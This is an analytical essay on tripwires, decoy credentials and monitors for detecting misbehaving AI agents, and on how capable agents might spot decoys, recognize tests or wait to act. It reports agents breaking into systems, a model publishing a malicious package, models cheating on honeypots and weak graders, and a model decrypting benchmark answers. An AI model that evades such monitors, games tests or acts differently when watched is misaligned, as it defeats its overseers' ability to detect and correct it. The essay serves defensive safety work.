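Even an accurate alarm is useful only if someone can act on it in time. Tracebit reports that agents in the June benchmark took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator rights, and that canaries gave a median of eight minutes' warning before the first critical action. There was less time to respond in the October trials, where agents reached at least one objective within five minutes in 41 of 71 runs with ordinary canaries. Tracebit counted any of nine objectives as success in those trials, including reading protected data, so an agent could succeed long before it controlled the whole account. A person who checks security messages every half hour would be too late in most of these cases.

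Traps can slow an agent down. In one set of October runs, GLM-5.3 took an average of 31 minutes to reach its first objective when Tracebit encrypted some of the bait, compared with four minutes at baseline. It still succeeded in all ten runs. Operators could hardly use such traps on their own agents, because the agents would waste hours on the same bait during honest work.

For its own agents, an operator has a better option, which is to stop the agent automatically. Anthropic now has a monitor that can block the tool call, end the task and alert a person, as eSecurity Planet reports. Whether an automatic stop makes sense depends on how reliable the alarm is. If p is the chance that an alarm is true, L the harm that a stop would prevent, and c the cost of interrupting an honest session, stopping is worthwhile when

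p × L > (1 − p) × c

For the decoys in the earlier example, p is 83%, so stopping the agent is justified if the misconduct would do more than a fifth as much harm as the interruption. For the transcript reader, p is 0.9%, so the misconduct would have to do more than 111 times as much harm. An operator could therefore let a well-placed decoy stop any agent immediately, but should probably let the transcript reader do so only where the possible damage is severe, such as during a change to a live payment system.

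For weaker alarms, an operator might wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for the same problem of low base rates. Responding to every alarm takes a lot of resources, but a system whose alarms everyone ignores is useless. In the example, a second alarm from an equally good and independent monitor would raise the chance of a real deviation from 0.9% to 45%, and a third would raise it to about 99%.

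Alarms from the same session are rarely independent. A monitor that wrongly flags one step of an unusual but honest task will probably flag the next step too, so three alarms may be little stronger evidence of misconduct than one. The agent also keeps working while the operator waits for more alarms. Pausing the agent and suspending its credentials until someone has reviewed the alarm would be less disruptive than ending the task, so the operator could act on weaker alarms.

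Some harm is hard to reverse even after a fast response. Outside machines installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package in the hour before PyPI removed it. An alarm on the upload might have led to faster removal, but only an earlier alarm could have given someone a chance to stop the package from going online.

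## Can a capable agent learn where the tripwires are?

Most figures for how often decoys catch agents come from agents that had no particular reason to look for alarms. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggested tripwires, but it also contains the best-known argument for distrusting them. If an AI system has aims that its developers would reject, and is intelligent enough to understand its position, it has a reason to cooperate while they can still correct it and to act on its own aims only when they can no longer stop it. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn".

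Babcock and colleagues apply similar reasoning to monitoring. They expect an unsafe system to seek resources and protect itself whatever its final goal, which would motivate it to falsify tests and avoid people's attention until it was confident they could no longer control it. On this view, the agents that most worry safety researchers will avoid the tripwires or wait to misbehave, so the absence of alarms is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

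Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has a conflicting aim, and that an agent without one would never trip an alarm. If an agent with such an aim had a 95% chance of tripping an alarm within a month, a month without alarms would lower the operator's estimate to about 0.6%. If that agent knew where the alarms were and had only a 5% chance of tripping one, identical logs would lower the estimate only to about 9.5%.

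The argument applies only to agents that think about detection. An overeager or confused agent has no reason to look for tripwires, and in the four break-ins Claude did not try to hide what it was doing. For an agent that thinks about detection, a lot depends on how much it can find out. It might recognize a decoy or a staged test, read about tripwires in its training data, learn from blocks and alarms, or get information from other agents.

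### Recognizing a decoy

Suppose an agent finds m real credentials and k decoys, recognizes a share r of the decoys, and picks at random from everything else. The chance that one pick hits a decoy falls from k/(m + k) to

k(1 − r) / (m + k(1 − r))

| Decoys recognized, out of five (with five real credentials) | Chance that one pick hits a decoy | Chance that at least one of three picks does |
|---|---|---|
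| None | 50% | 92% |
| Two | 38% | 82% |
| Four (r = 0.8) | 17% | 50% |
| All five | 0% | 0% |

The operator would need 25 decoys to bring the chance back to 50% when r is 0.8. Recognition also weakens deterrence, which depends on the share of decoys among the credentials the agent is still willing to try.

People can make agents better at spotting decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where the share of open-source honeypots (decoy machines) that an agent correctly identified rose from 19% to 97%. If the same rates held for credentials, and half of them were decoys, an agent that avoided the decoys it recognized would have a 3% chance of hitting one on each pick, down from 45%.

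The obvious countermeasure is to make decoys more realistic. In Weinberg's simulations, scanning programs flagged 39% of the decoy credentials made from templates and 13% of those tailored to the organization. With these figures for r, the chance that a given pick is a decoy is 38% with template decoys and 47% with tailored ones. This is a useful gain, but a real agent may notice quite different things from a simulated scanner.

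A tripwire that goes off when the model reads a file, like Anthropic's honeytokens, depends much less on realism, although the file's name or location could still make the model suspicious.

### Recognizing a test

A honeypot test is one large decoy, and a model may recognize it too. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The easiest way to measure it is to count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but this misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down.

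*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to look for suspicions that a model doesn't voice. The method trains two copies of a model together. One describes the model's internal activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone, which works only if the description contains enough of the right information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

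Anthropic now regularly reports the share of audit transcripts in which readings of the model's activations connect awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more indicating such a connection. According to cheema, 43% of the transcripts reached that score for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

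*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how agents on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. All six models did worse in the tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

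Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Stating that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the test's true objective or a false one shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence will presumably push past the warning, and the test then measures its guess about what the researchers want. *Demand characteristics*, an essay on models that seek reward, compares this to a guard in the Stanford Prison Experiment who turns cruel because the researchers seem pleased. The story is partly invented, but it illustrates the problem well.

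O'Rahilly and Kaviani, who designed Siren, also report on evaluation awareness in their scenarios. Slashdot quotes O'Rahilly as saying that Claude seems to behave more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real, which agrees with Hsu and Arnesen.

Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, may be an exception. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a honeypot prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result. They found that mentioning the objective makes the difference, and peralice's line mentions both the test and what it measures.

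Cheating fell by about four-fifths, from 34% to 7%. If a model recognized every test without being told and reacted the same way, a developer would have to multiply the measured rate by about five to estimate how often it cheats in situations it didn't recognize as tests. But peralice had only a few days and chose one environment where the model already cheated. Since Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, it also seems to have often failed to recognize this honeypot, or recognized it and cheated anyway.

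Agents are less likely to recognize a test when the scenario is realistic, especially if it is built from real sessions. Developers can also measure how much recognition matters by running each scenario three ways: with no notice, with a notice that it is a test, and with a notice that names the objective. If the agent behaves the same in all three, it matters little whether the agent had guessed it was being tested. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly, which seems at least as useful as counting how often models mention a test.

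### Published descriptions

Developers publish a lot about their tests and alarms, and models learn from public text. The clearest evidence that such knowledge can defeat a test comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks models to find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out that it was taking a benchmark, identified which one, and decrypted the answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model went through a list of known benchmarks and ruled out one called GAIA after checking 122 of its questions. It then found the password for BrowseComp in public code and obtained all 1,266 answers.

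Benchmark designers try to keep their tests out of training data by putting a canary string, a long random marker, in each file and asking AI companies to drop any document that contains it. The marker also helps detect leaks, because a model that can reproduce it must have been trained on it. OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests with such a marker, had accidentally got into the training data. Users later got GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reproduce the marker.

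Anthropic put a canary string at the end of its BrowseComp report, presumably to keep the report out of training data. If a model can recite such a string, a filter meant to catch it missed at least one copy. This doesn't prove that the model was trained on the answers, since some pages quote the string without the test.

Some researchers want to filter much more. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes removing details of specific training environments, tests and oversight methods from the data of potentially dangerous models. Cam admits that the case relies heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments, and colleagues at the research group Geodesic are running experiments on it. *The case for removing alignment and ML research* describes a cruder version that drops the main alignment forums and all machine-learning preprints. It predicts large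 safety gains with almost no loss of general ability, which seems optimistic for models whose developers want help with machine-learning research.

Another proposal is to publish less. *Consider keeping your threat models private* advises people who think of a new way an AI system could misbehave to tell only those well placed to act on it. The essay acknowledges that outside researchers would then know less about the risks that leading groups take most seriously, and that the discussion would lose contributions from public forums. It also gives some reasons to worry less. One is that Hu et al., whose experiment on training data prompted part of the worry, needed a very large amount of data to get their main effects.

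Neither proposal stops an agent with web access from looking things up during a task, as Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp. Operators would do better to assume that an agent knows the general design and to keep only the particulars secret, which means keeping them off the web and out of any repository the agent can read. An agent that has read Anthropic's honeytoken post knows that operators may plant strings among a cluster's stored secrets, but it doesn't know which strings, or whether this operator has planted any. This general knowledge may even help the operator, since announced decoys slowed human attackers in the Tularosa study.

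### What a block gives away

An agent that gets an error immediately after accessing something has learned that it was probably guarded. The agent may then try another way to reach the same goal. In the BrowseComp case, Opus 4.6's web tool couldn't process the encrypted file, so the model searched for another copy and found one on Hugging Face. That was an ordinary technical obstacle, but an agent could treat a security block the same way.

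A silent alarm alerts the operator without revealing the tripwire to the agent. The agent carries on, so the investigator can see what it was trying to do, but it may do serious harm in the meantime. In a honeypot test inside a sealed outer sandbox, the agent can do almost no harm, so a silent alarm is clearly the better choice. On a live system with customer data, the operator should usually block the agent and accept that this may reveal the tripwire.

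Anthropic's honeytokens avoid part of this trade-off. The refused request never reaches the model, so the model can't draw any conclusion from it in that conversation. But the agent's software still receives the error and could pass it on to a later session. After a silent alarm, the operator can also respond partially, for example by quietly canceling the agent's real credentials and leaving it running with nothing valuable in reach, though a careful agent might notice that too.

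A model doesn't normally remember a session after it ends, so it can learn from a past alarm only if something carries the information forward, such as a notes file, a log it can read, or further training on the transcript. An operator can fairly easily keep alarm records out of the notes and logs by storing them on a system the agent can't reach. Babcock and colleagues recommended something similar in 2017, when they treated information that should be kept from the AI as a separate category of sensitive information.

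### Information from other agents

Agents can also learn from one another, sometimes unintentionally. The Tildes forum thread *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* quotes Anthropic's report, which describes online shops that create a permanent page for every search, even if no product matches. When an agent searches for a long, peculiar question from the benchmark, the shop puts the question in the page's address and title. A later agent working on the same question can find that page and infer that others have searched for it.

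This evidence is modest, because the leftover pages contained questions, not the locations of alarms. But it shows how one agent can leave traces that another finds, even when they can't message each other. In Tracebit's trials, agents also used footholds that earlier agents had left behind. Agents on the same team can pass on information more easily because they share files and report to one another, so one that hits a tripwire can tell the others.

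Operators can make it harder for agents to pass on what they learn about tripwires by resetting the environment after each session and giving each agent its own notes. They can also plant different honeytokens in each session. One agent's discovery is then of little use to the next, and a honeytoken from one session that turns up in another shows that information has passed between them. The operator needs to record which honeytokens went into which session, but this is easy to automate. Resetting is harder when agents share a long-lived repository, because they work together through it.

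### Training on caught cases

When a tripwire catches an agent, the developer has a transcript of the behavior it wants to remove, and an obvious next step is to train the model on it with the misconduct marked as wrong. The model may learn to respect boundaries, or it may only learn to avoid that kind of tripwire. The developer can't tell which by repeating the same test, because the score improves either way.

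Reinforcement learning could easily teach an agent to avoid setting off alarms without making it respect boundaries any more than before, because it reinforces whatever scores well. If alarms decide which behavior gets rewarded, they become part of the grader, the program or model that scores the agent's work. The agent can then raise its score by learning what sets them off.

Anthropic's experience with two models from 2025 suggests the same. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, an essay written the day that model came out, notes that Anthropic had trained the earlier Sonnet 4.5 on prompts resembling its honeypot tests. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic instead used other exercises, such as chats where a user's problem had a convenient but unethical solution.

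Anthropic then adjusted both models' internal activations to suppress the sense of being tested. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more, while Opus 4.5 behaved about the same. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5's good scores depended partly on recognizing tests. Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, so it apparently still recognized tests but relied on that less. The honeypot prompts may not be the whole explanation, because Anthropic removed some parts of its training that had encouraged reasoning about being tested, and it isn't clear whether those parts were only the honeypot prompts.

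A model may become better at recognizing tests even when the obvious examples are removed from its training data. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a researcher describes a training run meant to reduce scheming. Evaluation awareness rose even though the run was very short and the team had removed every example in which the model mentioned being tested. The speaker expects the same to happen to anyone who trains modern models with reinforcement learning.

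peralice's results show what avoiding only known bait could look like. Fable 5.2 cheated in close to 0% of runs in almost every environment of a new honeypot benchmark, and about 10% on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task with accidental flaws in its scoring, after peralice raised the target so that it would be hard to reach honestly. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. One task is thin evidence for a claim about a whole model, but it is the right comparison to make.

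These findings are why some tripwires should be held out of training. Suppose an agent takes the bait in 20% of scenarios, and training on half of them reduces this to 1% in that half. If the rate in the other half falls to 2%, the agent has probably learned something general. If it only falls to 18%, the agent has mostly learned to recognize the bait it trained on. The held-out scenarios have to differ from the training scenarios in more than their passwords, since an agent that recognizes one badly configured shared folder will probably recognize them all.

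A held-out test also becomes less reliable with use. A developer that trains a model in ten ways and releases the version with the best Siren score has, in effect, trained on Siren a little, even if no model saw a scenario during training. Someone outside the training team should therefore keep a second set of scenarios, use it rarely and record each use. When a model fails a scenario in that set, the developer can train on the same kind of fault in different settings, roughly as Anthropic did with the chats for Opus 4.5, and save the transcript of the failure for checking the result. This gives up some of the most relevant training data, but otherwise the developer would have no reliable way to tell whether the training worked.

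The essay on Opus 4.5 instead recommends telling a model openly that a scenario is hypothetical and training it to act as it would in a real one. A commenter objects that this could teach the model to recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Basing the reward only on the final action, not on the reasoning, might avoid that.

### Rotation and alarms on real assets

Rotation means regularly replacing and moving decoys. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance per week of learning about any given decoy. After a year without changes, it would know about 65% of them. With five decoys and five real credentials, its chance of picking a decoy would fall from 50% to about 26%. If the operator replaced every decoy every four weeks, the agent would never know more than about 8% of them, and the chance would stay near 48%.

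Rotating decoys works well against an agent that learned about them from leaked strings or old logs. It doesn't stop an agent from recognizing new decoys on sight if they have the same flaws as the old ones, and it helps little if the operator keeps putting them in the same folder. Rotation also creates work, and a decoy left over from last year may trigger an alert when nobody remembers what it was for.

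An operator can also put alarms on real assets. The agent can't get around such an alarm by telling real credentials from false ones, because the real credential is what it wants. If a share a of thefts of real credentials also raises an alarm, the chance of detection per pick becomes

(k(1 − r) + am) / (m + k(1 − r))

With five of each and r = 0.8, increasing a from 0 to 10% raises the chance from 17% to 25%, and increasing a to 50% raises the chance to 58%. The chance can't fall below a, even if the agent recognizes every decoy.

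The drawback of monitoring real credentials is false alarms, since honest work uses them too. An operator can reduce false alarms by issuing a separate credential for each task, so that any use outside that task is suspicious. Decoys are still useful because they cause few false alarms, but they shouldn't be the only sensors where a capable agent might recognize them.

### The cost of suspicion

An agent that wants to avoid decoys will also avoid some real things by mistake. If it wrongly rejects a share f of the real credentials, the chance that a pick hits a decoy is

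k(1 − r) / (m(1 − f) + k(1 − r))

When f equals r, this is k/(m + k), the same as for an agent that recognizes no decoys. Suspicion therefore helps an agent only as far as it can tell decoys from real credentials. With five of each, an agent that rejects 80% of both has one real credential and one decoy left, and half of its picks still hit the decoy. An agent that rejects everything avoids the decoys but can't steal any real credentials either.

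Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, use the same kind of trade-off to trace agents that belong to strangers. The victim of a harmful agent sees what it does, and the company that hosts its model sees the model calls and the account behind them, but neither can connect the agent's actions to the account. In their method, an authorized investigator puts a chosen signal where the agent will read it, then asks the company to search its logs from a short period for that signal.

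If the agent's operator isn't trying to hide, a distinctive string is enough of a signal, such as an invented returns code in a support message. An operator who is trying to hide can filter out odd strings, so Chocron and colleagues put the signal in content the agent needs to do its job properly, such as the combination of topic and tone in a phone call. In experiments with communication, web and hacking agents, these signals held up against attempts to remove them.

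Pasquini and colleagues build honeypots on a similar principle. To get the credentials, an attacking agent first has to do something that reveals information about itself, such as write a record of the change it is supposedly making. About 90% of the time, they could tell which of 15 models was attacking from its stated name and writing habits. The writing was still useful evidence when they told six models to give a false name. An agent that refuses to write anything doesn't get the credentials.

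Both designs target agents that need something from the defender, and do little about an agent that waits. In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) consider a misaligned agent that behaves as if it were in a test unless it is certain that it isn't, and only then acts on its aims. They propose making real use look more like a test, so that the agent is never certain. Making tests more realistic doesn't help, because this agent already treats everything as a test.

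Deliberately making live systems hard to tell apart from tests could work on an agent that behaves better when it suspects a test, but it could make other agents more dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real internet while treating its surroundings as simulated. The models that Hsu and Arnesen studied also behaved worse in tests than in real use. The approach seems too risky until developers know whether a model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test.

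A better reply to the waiting argument is that a model runs in many copies. Suppose each copy that tries to steal a credential has only a 3% chance of hitting a decoy. If 100 copies each make one independent attempt, the chance of catching at least one is about 95%, and that one case would give the developer reason to suspect them all. Copies of the same model probably recognize and miss the same decoys, so the operator should vary the decoys from place to place. Even then, the calculation assumes many attempts. If an agent waits for a single opportunity that would put it beyond correction, the first alarm it sets off may be the only one anyone can act on.
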